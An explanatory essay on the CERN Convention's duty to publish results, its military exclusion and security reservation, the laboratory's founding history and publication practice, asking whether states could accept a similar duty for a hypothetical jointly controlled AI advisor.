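# CERN's duty to publish its results, its commercial and security limits, and whether a jointly controlled AI advisor could accept the same duty

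## What the CERN Convention promises to publish

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Its accelerators collide protons and other particles at very high energies, and physicists study what comes out. They found the Higgs boson there in 2012. European states founded CERN through the CERN Convention, a treaty they concluded in Paris on 1 July 1953 and which came into force on 29 September 1954. The states party to it (the member states) fund the laboratory and govern it through a Council, where each has one vote regardless of how much it pays. In CERN's scale of contributions for 2026, Germany pays about 20.4 per cent and Estonia about 0.17 per cent. There were 25 member states in May 2026, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch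 institute for subatomic physics.

Under Article II.1 of the Convention, CERN has no concern with work for military requirements. The same sentence of the article requires CERN to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available in some other way.

Could states accept a duty to publish like CERN's for a joint AI advisor? Such an advisor would be a hypothetical AI system, better than human experts, that several states control together and that answers questions but leaves people to decide what to do. Like a physics laboratory, it would produce information, so its owners would have to settle whether everyone gets the answers or only they do. The usual explanation of CERN's openness is that its results gave states little military advantage, meaning little gain in the ability to attack, defend or coerce. If CERN could publish everything only for that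 reason (call this claim the precondition), states would find it hard to accept the same duty for an advisor that is good at questions about weapons. Judging this first requires knowing what CERN's members agreed to, and the Convention's text is narrower than its reputation in some places and stricter in others.

### Article II.1, phrase by phrase

The wording of Article II.1 did not change when the members amended the Convention in 1971. HMSO's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), the British government's edition, has the original English text. Uradni list's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave* (2025), Slovenia's act of ratification, has the same article in the amended English text.

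Under the Convention, CERN exists so that European states can work together on nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and on other research "essentially related thereto". Physicists do pure and fundamental research to learn how nature behaves, with no product in mind. The related research includes work the physics depends on, such as designing a magnet or a particle detector, though the drafters gave no test of how close the relation has to be. This statement of purpose doesn't mention secrecy, but it determines what sort of results CERN will have to publish.

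The Convention also excludes military work. In the English text, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". In the French text, it refrains from "toute activité à fins militaires", any activity for military ends. The Dutch treaty series prints the two texts side by side in *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (Tractatenblad, 1953). In a section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the physicist John Ellis of King's College London finds the French "perhaps" clearer.

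A "requirement" can be something that an armed service has asked for, so a lawyer could argue that the English text covers only work that a defence ministry ordered or specified. The French word "fins" means purposes, which can be anyone's, so a physicist who set out on his own initiative to improve a weapon would break the French rule even if no ministry had ordered the work. But the English phrase "have no concern with" is wider than the French for "refrain from", since it might bar CERN from associating with other people's military work as well as from doing its own. The two texts are equally authoritative, so neither overrides the other.

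According to Ellis, CERN's practice follows the wider reading on both points. He describes a visit with a CERN Director-General to a possible partner that ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military laser systems. Some of CERN's partner institutes have military groups, he writes, but a fence separates them from the civilian researchers, and only the civilians may collaborate. Governance slides from CERN (2017) paraphrase the rule as "No work for military purposes", which is closer to the French.

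In both versions, the military exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not on what somebody could later do with the result. If an experiment run purely for knowledge produced something an army could use, CERN would not have breached the exclusion, and it would still have a duty to publish the finding. Article II.1 has no exception for dual-use results, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

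The Convention does not define "result". The measured mass of a particle is clearly a result. It is less clear whether the recorded collisions from which physicists calculated that mass are results too, and a failed prototype could be classed either way.

The phrase "experimental and theoretical work" covers the two usual branches of physics. But Article II separately mentions the "construction and operation" of laboratories. A narrow reading could therefore treat building machines as distinct from experimental work, which would put an accelerator's drawings outside the duty. Accelerator design would fall within the duty on a broader reading, because it is research "essentially related" to the physics and involves many experiments of its own. The wording slightly favours the narrow reading but does not settle the point.

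The word "its" may be the most awkward in the clause, because it is unclear whether the results of experiments at CERN are CERN's own. Much of the physics there belongs to large collaborations of universities and institutes. Wells (2024), in *Governance of CERN and LHC collaborations, Open Science*, counts more than 3,000 members each in ATLAS and CMS, two of the four large experiments on the Large Hadron Collider, and notes that such groups publish under the collaboration's name. Funding agencies in many countries are responsible for financing, building and operating the experiments, according to CERN's *Member States*, and CERN pays only part of the cost.

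The General Conditions (CERN, 2008), CERN's standard terms for experiments, place a stronger duty to publish on CERN than on the collaborating institutions. CERN is "bound by its Convention" to publish or otherwise release its results, while the institutions "shall strive to publish" data and knowledge from the experiment in open access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. (The CERN document server lists a 2020 edition, with the 2008 one as a former version.) On the strictest reading, the treaty duty covers only CERN's share of the science, and contracts and custom cover the rest. However, under the 2008 terms visiting researchers register as associated members of CERN's personnel and come under the Director-General's authority, which makes it easier to call their work CERN's own.

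The promise ends with "or otherwise made generally available", so CERN need not use a journal. In 1953 a report sent to libraries would presumably have been enough, and today a file on a public server would be. The most important word is "generally" ("généralement accessibles" in French), because a report that went only to member governments would not satisfy it on any natural reading. Under Article III.3 of the original treaty, a state that had not paid for an activity had no right to participate in it. The drafters put no such condition on the results, so a country that contributes nothing may read the same papers as Germany.

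### What the duty leaves open

Article II.1 sets no deadline for publication. CERN could hold a result for ten years, publish it, and fairly argue that it had kept the letter of the treaty. The article also sets no price, format or level of detail, and it does not specify whether a reader must get enough information to repeat the work.

The Convention does not mention raw data, inventions or engineering designs, so it does not rule out patents. Ellis writes that CERN takes the publication provision "very seriously", insists on open access for all its research, and has recently extended the principle of openness to infrastructure, software and hardware. That extension looks like policy, since the Convention doesn't mention any of the three, and CERN could presumably narrow it again without an amendment.

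CERN can keep its internal discussions private while publishing its findings. Article V.2 of the Convention names audited annual accounts and an annual report as documents the Council must publish. The Convention has no matching rule for minutes, drafts, legal advice or the reasons for turning down a proposed experiment. Article 4 of the 2004 Protocol on CERN's privileges and immunities protects that privacy by making CERN's archives and documents inviolable, wherever they are and whoever holds them. Under Article 8, the states party to the Protocol may not restrict the circulation of CERN's publications "in any way".

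### A field chosen in advance

The next paragraph of the treaty, Article II.2, narrows this duty by confining CERN to a list of activities. CERN may build and run laboratories for research on high-energy particles, including cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. It may also organise international co-operation in nuclear research, including theoretical work, contacts between scientists, the spreading of information and advanced training. The list does not include reactors or plants for separating isotopes.

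The 1953 version was more specific about the machines. Its basic programme had two accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts and a smaller synchro-cyclotron of about 600 megaelectronvolts. Any supplementary programme needed the approval of two thirds of all member states. By 1971 CERN had outgrown that plan, and the amended article provides for more than one laboratory and for larger machines. It is arguably stricter in one respect, because every new programme must now fall within the list in Article II.2, whereas the original required supplementary programmes only to fit the general description in Article II.1. A new programme still needs the approval of two thirds of all member states, and the Council must define the programme when approving it.

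So the members agreed on the subject before they gave up control over the results. A government that signed could estimate from the list what kind of knowledge it was promising to publish. A joint AI advisor's subject would change with every question, so it would have no such boundary unless its owners wrote one.

The list also allows CERN to collaborate with and advise other research institutions ("national research institutions" in the 1953 text), which is closer to an AI advisor's work than particle physics is. Advice might sometimes count as a result of experimental or theoretical work, if it rests on a new calculation. A recommendation on how to organise a laboratory probably does not, and CERN could apparently give it in confidence. The publication duty is therefore weakest for advice, which is what the AI system would exist to give.

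### The security reservation

The Convention does have a security exception, and it belongs to the states. In the 1953 text this security reservation is Article III.4(b). In the amended text it is Article III.6(b), with the same substance. (On CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory's web copy of the amended treaty, the automatic numbering slips and the clause appears under 5.)

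The paragraph requires member states to facilitate the exchange of people and of relevant scientific and technical information for CERN's activities. But no state has to communicate information in its possession, or permit anyone else to communicate it, so far as it considers that this "would be contrary to the interests of its security".

The most important words are "it considers", because they make the state the sole judge of whether communication would harm its security, and it owes the Council no evidence. "Permit" extends the protection beyond the government's own files, for example to information that a national laboratory would like to share against its government's wishes. The French text refers to the "exigences" (demands or needs) of the state's security, where the English has "interests". Needs sound harder to show than interests, but the difference can hardly matter much when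 the state is the sole judge in both languages.

More importantly, the reservation opens with the words "nothing in this paragraph", so it limits the duty of exchange in Article III but does not affect Article II. CERN has no security reservation of its own, so it must publish what it finds even though states may withhold what they already know.

If a defence laboratory in a member state discovers a better way to detect some kind of radiation and classifies it, the state need not tell CERN. But if physicists at CERN then work out the same method in their own experiments, CERN has to publish it as a result of its own work, even if the state objects. Article VI.4 also forbids member states to try to influence CERN's staff, and forbids the staff to take instructions from any government.

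The 2004 Protocol softens this a little. Under its Article 15, nothing in the Protocol affects a state's right to take precautionary measures for its security, and CERN must co-operate with the government concerned to prevent its activities from harming that security. A state could invoke Article 15 against the free circulation that Article 8 protects. It would have a weaker case against the publication duty, which is in a different treaty. Still, a government with a serious security concern has a legal ground for raising it with CERN, though it has no veto.

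### Who could enforce the duty, and who could change it

If CERN stopped publishing, the Council would be the first body able to act. It sets the organization's scientific policy, normally by a simple majority of the members present and voting, and it can dismiss a Director-General by two thirds of all member states, currently 17 votes. The CERN Legal Service, which reports to the Director-General, advises the Council on interpreting and applying the Convention.

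The case is harder when the Council itself wants secrecy, but a dissenting member state can then use Article XI. If member states dispute the interpretation or application of the Convention and the Council's good offices do not settle the matter, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice unless the states concerned agree on another method. Only member states can use this procedure, and only against each other, so the dissenter would have to frame its complaint as a dispute with the governments that voted for secrecy, not with CERN.

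Scientists, journals and non-member states have even fewer ways to enforce the duty to publish. They have no standing under Article XI, and CERN's immunity from legal process largely prevents them from suing in national courts, with narrow exceptions such as road accidents and cases where the Council waives immunity. The Protocol provides for arbitration between a state and CERN, but only over the Protocol's own meaning. Under the 2008 General Conditions, unresolved disputes within an experiment go to the President of the Council, whose decision is final. These could include disputes over the institutions' promise to strive for open access. Expulsion, the sanction in Article XIII, is also poorly suited to enforcing publication, because it punishes a member for failing in its own obligations, and the obligation to publish is CERN's.

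It is uncertain whether any state has ever raised a formal dispute over the publication duty. Ellis discusses CERN's observance of both halves of the sentence and mentions no such dispute. This is weak evidence, since the Council could settle a disagreement through its good offices without leaving much public trace.

Repealing the duty would be much harder than evading it. The Council can only recommend an amendment to the Convention. Each of the 25 member states must then accept it in writing, so any one of them can veto it. The only general revision took about three years, from the Council's recommendation in December 1967 until it took effect in January 1971.

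Members can reinterpret the Convention without amending it. Article II.1 still refers to collaboration among "European States", yet Cernipedia's *CERN Member States* lists Israel among the 25. The members admitted Israel under Article III.2, which requires a unanimous decision but refers only to "other States". Gaps in the publication duty are even easier to fill. The treaty sets no deadline, so a rule delaying publication by a year would not contradict its text, and the Council could probably adopt one by simple majority.

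## Three explanations of why CERN could stay open

The Convention gives the Council so much discretion to delay publication that its wording alone doesn't explain why CERN has kept publishing for seventy years.

The most common explanation is that the founders picked a field that governments had little reason to classify. A less flattering one is that open European physics served the interests of powerful states, especially the United States. Third, some of the founders said they wanted free communication for its own sake, after a war in which physicists had learned to keep secrets. These can all be partly true, and some of the people involved fit more than one. But they lead to different expectations about whether a science can stay open once it becomes useful to armies, and a joint AI advisor would probably be useful to them from its first day.

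### From Lausanne to Geneva

In December 1949 some 150 people met in Lausanne for the European Cultural Conference, a gathering of the European Movement, which campaigned for a united Europe. Raoul Dautry of the French Atomic Energy Commission told them that no single country could bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, according to a press report, *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*. He also read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who proposed a joint research institution with more money than any national laboratory had. Oddly, as Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, remarked, the message did not mention nuclear physics. (Lew Kowarski helped to plan the laboratory and directed one of its first working groups.)

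Petitjean (2006) writes in *Cool heads in the cold war* that the plan had the support of scientists, officials and diplomats, but of no governments until Isidor Rabi took it up in June 1950. Rabi was a Nobel laureate from Columbia University and a member of the American delegation to UNESCO's General Conference in Florence. The resolution he got passed there authorised UNESCO to help set up regional research centres, but did not specify a subject or a machine.

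Pierre Auger, the French physicist who directed UNESCO's natural sciences department, turned it into a project. He chose his own consultants and had them report to him personally, rather than asking governments to send official experts, so the governments had a worked-out plan in front of them when they met in Paris in December 1951. François de Rose, a French diplomat, chaired that meeting. On 15 February 1952 eleven states signed a provisional agreement, and the signatories sent Rabi a message, now in CERN's archives, about "the project you fathered at Florence". The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi then ran the provisional organisation as its Secretary General. In June 1953 over 70 per cent of voters in a Geneva referendum approved the laboratory, and the Convention followed within weeks.

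### The precondition: accelerators without reactors

The case for the precondition starts with the choice of equipment. A European laboratory for nuclear research could have had both a reactor and an accelerator. A reactor sustains a chain reaction in uranium, which can generate power and also makes plutonium, a material used in bombs. An accelerator drives particles to high speed so physicists can study their collisions, and needs no chain reaction.

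Many Europeans thought Rabi was proposing exactly that. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island that nine American universities funded together, and Brookhaven was building both a large accelerator and a ten-megawatt research reactor. The historian John Krige argues in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi wanted to copy only Brookhaven's organisation, with governments in place of universities. *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged*, the report that The New York Times (1950) printed the next day, supports Krige. Rabi told the conference that he had in mind a large instrument of a kind under construction in America and Britain, and explained afterwards that he meant a cyclotron, which is an accelerator, not a reactor.

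Rabi's reasons are harder to reconstruct. According to Krige, he insisted that a reactor would divide the partners, because each government would want to protect its own atomic programme and its private dealings with Washington more than it wanted to pool resources. The equipment therefore had to help European physics "without directly reinforcing the industrial or military strength of the collaborating nations", in Krige's words.

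Rabi also had West Germany in mind. An Allied law of April 1946 still barred German scientists from applied nuclear physics and from building reactors. As late as August 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have a 30-MeV betatron, a small electron accelerator. A joint laboratory with a reactor would have had to leave the Germans out. According to Krige's *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005), the French were promoting such a laboratory, and Rabi wanted to signal that the United States would disapprove of it. The abstract of Krige's *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005) calls the inclusion of West Germany Rabi's main motive for withholding support from a reactor.

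Kowarski gives the founders' own explanation. After the war, the atom made governments more willing to spend, but in his words it also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". To attract the money without the secrecy, the scientists looked for a subject that would not "infringe directly the taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough for its successes to help the national programmes. High-energy physics fitted, and Kowarski says that Amaldi and Rabi discussed it in those terms just before Rabi's speech. In December 1950 a meeting of physicists in Geneva chose an accelerator.

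The founders disagreed about a particle physics programme. Dautry thought it too narrow, while the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers thought it too ambitious, according to Westfall's *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, a review of the laboratory's official history. The supporters of an accelerator won, and their choice would have made the duty to publish easier to accept. According to *CERN*, an essay by a historian of the laboratory on the website Shells and Pebbles, research on nuclear energy was politically much too sensitive to share, whereas a giant accelerator had "little to no direct use for military applications" and cost more than any one country would pay.

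The founders' earlier careers give this some support. Several of them, including Auger, Amaldi, Rabi and de Rose, had met through the United Nations commission that was supposed to put atomic energy under international control. It dealt with the dangerous part of nuclear science and never produced a working system of control. Much the same group then worked on the safer part and had a treaty within four years of Lausanne. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the commission also differed from CERN in needing Soviet agreement.

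Kowarski's account also complicates the precondition. If the founders wanted a field near enough to fission to benefit national atomic programmes, they expected its results to be useful to governments, though indirectly. It was also not obvious in 1950 that high-energy physics would stay remote from weapons. Krige points out that it had not yet separated from nuclear research, and that the word "physics" made people think of reactors, bombs and state secrets. So the choice of accelerators was partly a forecast about where the physics would lead, and governments relied on that forecast when they agreed to the publication duty.

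Physicists also had military value apart from their findings. In early 1950 Ernest Lawrence turned his accelerator laboratory in Berkeley to work on the hydrogen bomb, and Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. Rabi was glad of the change at Berkeley, and told Lawrence's team that they had been "playing around" with cyclotrons for four years. A government that wanted to deny rivals a military advantage might have worried more about CERN's training of physicists than about its papers.

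If harmless science is a precondition for the duty to publish, then once a branch of CERN's work gained military value, one would expect the Council to stop publishing it or the members to move it elsewhere. The members had already placed reactor work elsewhere before CERN opened. When six European states pooled their civil nuclear research in 1958, they used a separate body, Euratom.

The prospects for a joint AI advisor would then be poor, because its owners could not avoid the secrecy problem by choosing a harmless subject in advance. They could forbid questions about weapons, roughly as CERN left out the reactor. But that ban would be much harder to enforce than a list of permitted machines, and the owners might not want to give up the answers.

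### Interest: what the United States got out of it

Krige argues more broadly that Rabi's initiative served American science and foreign policy. He doesn't deny that Rabi was sincere. Rabi had trained in Hamburg in the 1920s, and the ruin of European science distressed him. But the State Department authorised the resolution, and Krige identifies several things the United States stood to gain.

One explanation is that an open CERN supplied the United States with basic research. Alan Waterman, the first director of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all grown from foreign discoveries that Americans could readily access. In May 1950, a State Department panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner, with Rabi among its members, had reported that America's proven strength lay in applying discoveries. On this view,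 the country that is best at using science gains the most when everybody publishes. It also suited the United States for Europeans to do unclassified physics while Americans returned to weapons work.

The laboratory suited American policy on Germany too. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, depended on German recovery, which the French feared. Membership of CERN would let German physics revive inside an intergovernmental body that restricted it to non-military research. If Krige is right about this, the exclusion of military work, which reads like pacifism, was also a way to restrain a recent enemy. *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, a Physics Today review of the book in which Krige develops the argument, accepts that CERN was founded partly to make European science liberal and Western-leaning.

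Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* argues that CERN could have been a useful base for informal intelligence gathering, though he admits that this may sound conspiratorial. He draws on a classified appendix to the Berkner report. Because other countries now kept their science secret, the panel wanted competent American scientists to find out what foreigners knew by talking to them at conferences and in international bodies. The conversation should be "free and open" and should not arouse suspicion. A laboratory where the best physicists in Europe discussed their latest work would be well suited to this. But the appendix shows what the panel wanted from scientific exchange in general, and Krige names no American who used CERN in this way, so he claims only that the opportunity existed. Washington also worried about leaks to the Soviet Union from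 France's atomic commission, where Communists were strong, and a laboratory without secrets would avoid that risk.

His best evidence for the link between openness and surveillance comes from a US Atomic Energy Commission programme that sent radioactive isotopes to foreign researchers from 1947, starting with 28 isotopes of 19 elements. Recipients had to report every six months, publish in the open literature if possible, and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit and ask about the work. The duty to publish was therefore part of a security regime. The four commissioners who favoured the programme argued that the United States would "profit more quickly and more fully" than others from published findings. The fifth, Lewis Strauss, replied that isotopes could help metallurgy and petroleum chemistry, which are part of a country's capacity for war. He blocked a small shipment of phosphorus-32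 to Helsinki because it might reach the Soviets.

The history of reactors fits poorly with a simple version of the precondition. At the end of 1952, reactor technology was still a military secret in the United States. President Eisenhower then announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civil nuclear technology, partly as propaganda against the Soviet Union and partly to help an American reactor industry. By February 1956, officials had reviewed about 25,000 technical reports, declassifying about a third completely and opening about another quarter to engineers with limited clearance. Over those three years, the American interest in sharing reactor physics had changed far more than the physics itself.

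A defender of the precondition can fairly reply that military advantage is a lead over somebody else, so it shrinks as others catch up. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 had already made American secrecy less valuable, and both Krige and Petitjean connect the test with Rabi's offer in Florence. Secrets can therefore lose their military value without any change in the science. But then whether research is harmless depends on what rivals know as much as on the field, and a government has to reassess it whenever they learn something.

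Britain's behaviour fits the interest explanation quite well, since a country that is ahead has less to learn from a joint project. Petitjean writes that British physicists considered themselves ahead of the rest of Europe. Britain favoured a modest annex to Niels Bohr's laboratory in Copenhagen, and the British physicist Herbert Skinner called Auger's plan one of UNESCO's "high-flown and crazy ideas". Britain remained an observer while the organisation was provisional and joined when it became permanent. Britain's lead probably doesn't explain all of its reluctance, because Petitjean also mentions British doubts about how vague the plan was.

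Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, answered Krige in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), a letter to the same magazine. He called the Florence declaration an important milestone but said it mostly summed up two European efforts. One came from physicists such as Amaldi, Auger and Kowarski. The other came from politicians and from the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, whose cultural centre wanted a laboratory where scientists from all over Europe could work together in peace. Rabi himself said he "bowed out" after the resolution passed, because this was to be a European affair. In the same exchange, Khan (2005) traced the idea to Amaldi's visit to Massachusetts in July 1946.

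Schopper suggested another motive for Rabi, who he thought saw CERN as a peaceful compensation for the bomb. He quoted Rabi's speech at CERN's thirtieth anniversary in 1984, in which Rabi asked its scientists to be "guardians of this flame of European unity". The speech shows Rabi's idealism, but its remark that the bomb's success "had a large part in making CERN possible" might express either atonement or Kowarski's point that the bomb had made governments willing to pay for physics.

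Krige replied that he had meant to place CERN within the State Department's plans for Europe, not to assign credit. Schopper's letter does little to challenge that claim, since Americans could back a European idea for their own reasons. But it weakens any suggestion that American interest alone explains CERN's openness. The Europeans who drafted and ratified the Convention had their own motives, and the United States never became a member.

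If the sponsors' self-interest explains CERN's openness, the duty to publish could survive a discovery of some military value. The strongest sponsors would keep supporting publication as long as they expected to gain more from reading others' results than they lost by sharing their own. They would oppose it once a rival could exploit the results faster. Continued publication would therefore depend more on the balance between states than on the content of the papers.

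A joint AI advisor might fit this account better than it meets the precondition. Governments that distrust each other could want a record of what everyone asks and what the system answers, particularly on dangerous subjects. But that is a reason to share the record with the other owners, whereas CERN's duty is to make results generally available. The isotope programme called for both private reports and open publication, but only the reports and visits were needed for surveillance. Many who want a joint AI project also want it to provide an advantage over outsiders. CFG's *CERN for AI*, for example, lists stronger security and strategic autonomy among the benefits for Europe. States with that aim might well share answers only with each other.

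### Principle: openness as a purpose of the laboratory

De Rose, who had represented France on the UN atomic commission, remembered the founding differently. In *Origins*, a memoir in CERN's magazine, he writes that the pioneers wanted European co-operation and also wanted "to reintroduce complete freedom of communication and the sharing of knowledge" into nuclear science (De Rose, 2014). After Hiroshima people were afraid of physicists, he writes, and military use of their work had brought secrecy and cut research centres off from each other. CERN's statutes deliberately took the opposite approach. On this account, the founders set up the laboratory partly in order to publish, rather than publishing because they happened to have nothing to hide.

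De Rose was writing sixty years later about a success, and people tend to be generous about motives when they look back on successes. But there is evidence from the time. In his 1949 message, de Broglie said that the new centre absolutely had to make studies, publications and information circulate more easily. The Lausanne conference complained that there were more obstacles to cultural exchange than ten years earlier and called for an end to restrictions on books and magazines. A quatrain in *Deux initiatives du CEC* (1975), a booklet of documents from de Rougemont's centre, gives CERN's purpose as "for mankind to learn / Not for cities to burn". De Broglie also thought scientists could co-operate more easily than others because material and national interests played a smaller part in their work, a reason that belongs with the precondition.

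Amaldi is the best test of how far the principle would extend, because he tried to repeat CERN in a field with obvious military value. EPS News says he believed strongly in the open nature of science. According to CERN Courier, in the late 1950s he proposed a European organisation to launch a scientific satellite, the "Euroluna", and insisted that it follow the CERN model and have no military involvement. By early 1959 Auger had joined him. The organisation would have built its own launchers as well as satellites, with scientists and engineers in sole control. A European Space Agency (ESA) history calls the exclusion of the military the main pillar of the project.

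The scientists soon gave up launchers and confined themselves to satellites and small research rockets, according to Krige, who wrote another of the agency's histories. Meanwhile, Britain and France held high-level political talks about a joint launcher based on Blue Streak, a British rocket designed as a missile. So two of CERN's founders, with the same convictions and the same model, kept the part of the field that resembled particle physics and lost the part that resembled weapons. Launchers were also expensive, and governments might have wanted control of them for industrial reasons alone. Even so, the episode counts against the idea that the founders' principles would have been enough to keep CERN open without a suitable subject.

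A text on CERN's document server says the first founding principle was that CERN must be open to scientists from all nations, "irrespective of their system of government". But Petitjean writes that the organisers had explicitly excluded the countries of Eastern Europe since December 1950. Kowarski says that UNESCO invited all its European members to the conference a year later and that the Eastern countries did not respond. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though both would fit if nobody expected the Eastern countries to accept the invitation. Communist Yugoslavia did join, after its quarrel with Stalin. In either case, the Cold War restricted membership more than it restricted publication, since Soviet physicists could read the results.

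CERN's openness may also sustain itself. In his section of Altmann and colleagues, John Ellis defends CERN's refusal of military partners, saying that avoiding any association with military research "played a key role in enabling CERN to become a global research centre". About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries work on projects there. They have included teams from India and Pakistan, from Israel and Palestine, and from Iran and the United States. The argument seems to be that a government can let its physicists work beside an adversary's if it knows that neither side is doing weapons research and that both will see the results. The duty to publish in turn protects the exclusion of military work because, as Ellis notes, it is a further obstacle for any institute that wants to bring military or dual-use research into a collaboration.

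A rule against secret work can last even if its founders weren't especially virtuous, because it can attract people who dislike such work. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, the German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, says in the same collection that many of his colleagues chose fundamental research because it was not military. If DESY took on military work, they would have to act against their beliefs or leave. Management therefore has a practical reason to keep the rule even if it no longer shares those beliefs.

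A similar rule has been contested at DESY, where the directorate opened a discussion in June 2024 about whether the restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate, and opponents soon launched a petition. They could appeal to a guiding principle, whereas CERN's staff can appeal to a treaty that can be amended only if all member states agree. The principle may last at CERN partly because the founders put it in a treaty that later managers could not easily change.

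If principle explains CERN's openness, CERN would publish a militarily useful discovery or avoid work likely to lead to one, and many scientists would protest or leave if the Council tried to hide it. This is the only one of the three explanations under which the duty to publish should hold when publishing is against the member states' interests.

In that case, the owners of a joint AI advisor could hope to copy CERN by writing a publication duty and a military exclusion into the founding treaty, before anyone knows which answers will be valuable. It is less clear who would defend these rules. CERN has thousands of visiting physicists whose careers depend on open papers. An advisor might have a small technical staff and serve government officials, who have no professional reason to want their questions or the answers published.

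### Where the explanations part

All three explanations predict open publication when the science is harmless and its sponsors are on reasonable terms. Most of CERN's daily practice is therefore poor evidence for choosing between them, and the useful cases are those in which openness had disadvantages.

Openness can cost money when a result has commercial value. The precondition of low military value cannot explain why CERN would give away a result that is militarily harmless but worth money. If CERN keeps such results back, low military value is not sufficient for openness. If interest explains CERN's openness, member states should seek exceptions wherever their own companies stand to gain. If principle explains it, CERN should share results even when it could sell them. In a notice printed inside Kowarski's 1961 report, an early sign of generosity, CERN makes no claim to the inventions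 described in the report and offers them for free use by manufacturers and research institutes, though it may oppose anyone who tries to patent them. That looks like principle, but it might also have been the easiest way to avoid a quarrel between member states over whose firms should benefit.

Security pressure is another way to tell the explanations apart. If only the content of the science matters, governments should have little reason to interfere with a particle physics laboratory, even in a crisis. If interest matters, restrictions should follow alliances and wars, and they could fall on people and equipment while the papers stay open. Ellis lists adversaries who worked side by side at CERN, ending with Russia and Ukraine, "until recently". Particle physics did not become more dangerous when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the content of the science alone does not explain that change.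 Whether principle held depends on what CERN and its scientists did under the pressure, especially whether any result went unpublished.

It is unclear whether CERN's physics was as harmless as the precondition requires, since CERN took an early interest in fusion and weapons designers have had uses for accelerators. If nothing CERN published ever helped an army, the precondition still stands, but only because it has never been tested, and CERN's record is no guide to what happens when an AI project's answers are dangerous. If some of what it published did help, and CERN published it anyway with the governments' knowledge, the precondition is false as stated, and interest or principle must partly explain why CERN stayed open.

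## How papers and data become public at CERN

Article II.1 obliges CERN to publish but leaves the timing and form open, so CERN and its experiments have had to decide both themselves. On 4 July 2012, two of those experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found the Higgs boson. Anyone could read their papers within a month. CMS took about ten years to release all the collision data behind its paper, and ATLAS has so far released only a simplified sample from that period.

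### From a collision to a paper

In 2012, bunches of protons crossed inside each detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) up to 20 million times a second, producing more data than anyone could store. A system of fast electronics and computers, called the trigger, kept the data from a few hundred crossings a second and permanently discarded the rest, which can therefore never be published.

Analysts then picked out the recorded collisions that might contain a Higgs boson. The particle decays almost at once, so they looked for what it leaves behind, such as two energetic photons. From each pair they calculated the mass of the particle that could have produced it. Most pairs come from other processes and give a smooth spread of masses, while a new particle adds a bump at its own mass. Both experiments found a bump near 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). CMS had fixed its selection rules before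 its analysts looked at the part of the 2012 data where a signal might appear. Otherwise they could have unintentionally adjusted the rules until a random clump of events looked like a particle.

Colleagues then try to find mistakes. At CMS, a team presents its analysis first to a subgroup of tens of people, then to a group of hundreds, and finally to a meeting where any of the thousands of members can ask questions. Physicists reportedly often consider this harder to get through than a journal's review. Both the comparison and the description of the stages come from Summify, a machine-written summary of a lecture and so a weak source.

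The work stays confidential while this goes on. A physicist from outside ATLAS can see its unofficial results only under an arrangement for specified individuals. One such arrangement is a short-term association, which lets an outsider join an analysis that typically ends in a public paper or note. On its document server, CERN lists ATLAS notes with a full text for everyone and an "original communication" for ATLAS members only.

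CERN also checks papers itself. A collaboration currently uploads its paper with access fully closed, and a committee of the Experimental Physics department usually has to approve it before access opens. CERN estimates that this takes a week, or two days for a rapid approval.

The Higgs results were first presented as preliminary findings at a seminar. Such findings still usually appear in conference notes and public notes, according to ATLAS's *Public Results*. On 31 July 2012 both collaborations sent their papers to the journal Physics Letters B and put them online as preprints, which have not yet been refereed by a journal. The journal published them on 17 September, about three months after the detectors had recorded the last of the collisions used in the papers. The papers were free to read, and ATLAS had committed in 2007 to open access for all its publications.

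### Who pays for the journals

Since 2014, the Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics (SCOAP3) has made most particle physics papers free to read. Its partners pay into a common fund at CERN, which pays the publishers so that authors and readers don't have to. The partners include more than 3,000 libraries, research institutions and international organisations in 47 countries (Gentil-Beccot, 2026, *SCOAP3*). SCOAP3 covers 11 journals, which carry over 90 per cent of the field's publications, and it paid for 75,004 articles in its first ten years.

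The partners divide the cost by authorship. If four physicists write a paper, SCOAP3 credits a quarter of it to the country of each physicist's institute. SCOAP3's *Quantitative Analysis of the Geographical Distribution of High-Energy Physics Publications in 2022-2023* (2025) gives the shares for 2025 to 2027. The United States has the largest, at 16.3 per cent or about €1.89 million a year. China follows with 16.0 per cent, up from 9.7 per cent in the previous calculation. Russia and Iran also have shares, although the dispute over naming Russian institutes on papers complicated the count. Each partner pays 10 per cent extra to cover authors from countries that cannot reasonably contribute. CERN runs the scheme at its own expense and makes up any shortfall.

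SCOAP3's budget for the three years is about €31.7 million, or roughly €1,400 an article if physicists keep writing at the rate of 2022 and 2023. That is a small sum for governments that have already paid for a collider, and a rival government could always have read the articles by buying a subscription. So although SCOAP3 is good evidence of how widely CERN's results circulate, it is rather poor evidence of what states would accept for the sake of openness.

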